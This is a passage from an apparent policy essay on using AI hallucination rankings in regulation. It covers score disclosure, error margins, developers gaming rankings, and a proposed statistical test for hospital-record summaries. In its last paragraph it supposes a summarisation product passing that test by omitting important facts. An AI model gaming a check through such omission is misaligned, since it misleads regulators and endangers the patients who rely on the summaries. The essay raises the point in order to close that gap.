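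HalluHard, the academic ranking, has the most independent operator, but its headline rate covers only the claims a model makes. It also needs to measure how often models decline to answer or give too little information. A university team would need long-term funding to test new models as quickly as companies release them.

The condition about settings matters because settings can change a result a lot. Forlini notes a disclaimer on OpenAI's Astra launch page that scores are the maximum at any effort level. The page also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5% on a cybersecurity test, up from 5.5%, and OpenAI later told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. For official use, a score should come from a version and setting that customers can buy.

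Error margins should account for the choice of questions, mistakes by the judge model, and differences between runs. Without them, a regulator could penalize a developer for a difference that doesn't exist.

### The case for and against official use

Few agencies could test every new model themselves, but they can consult rankings at little cost, and rankings cover many competing models under the same conditions. A poor result can justify a closer look at a company's claims. The regulator can then run its own test before acting, so an error in the ranking need not lead to an unfair penalty.

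The strongest argument against giving rankings official status is that developers would gain more from gaming them. Developers already have commercial reasons to seek a flattering score, and a legal benefit would add another. Official status would also give a private publisher power over its own customers. Artificial Analysis, for example, could affect which of its clients may sell a product by changing its questions or weights.

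A disclosure rule would avoid much of this. Any company that advertised a hallucination rate would have to name the test, its date, the model version and the setting, define the rate, and give the abstention rate beside it. The government wouldn't have to endorse a ranking. xAI's undated claim would have broken the rule, and the rule would have let hospitals ask Pieces what "severe" meant.

If a regulator does want a pass mark, it would do better to commission a test for one use, such as summaries of hospital records. If clinicians checked 1,000 summaries and found errors in no more than 12, the regulator could be 95% confident that the product's true error rate was below 2%. A product with a true rate of 1% would still fail this test about one time in five. The regulator would also have to require that each summary include the important facts, or a product could pass by leaving them out.
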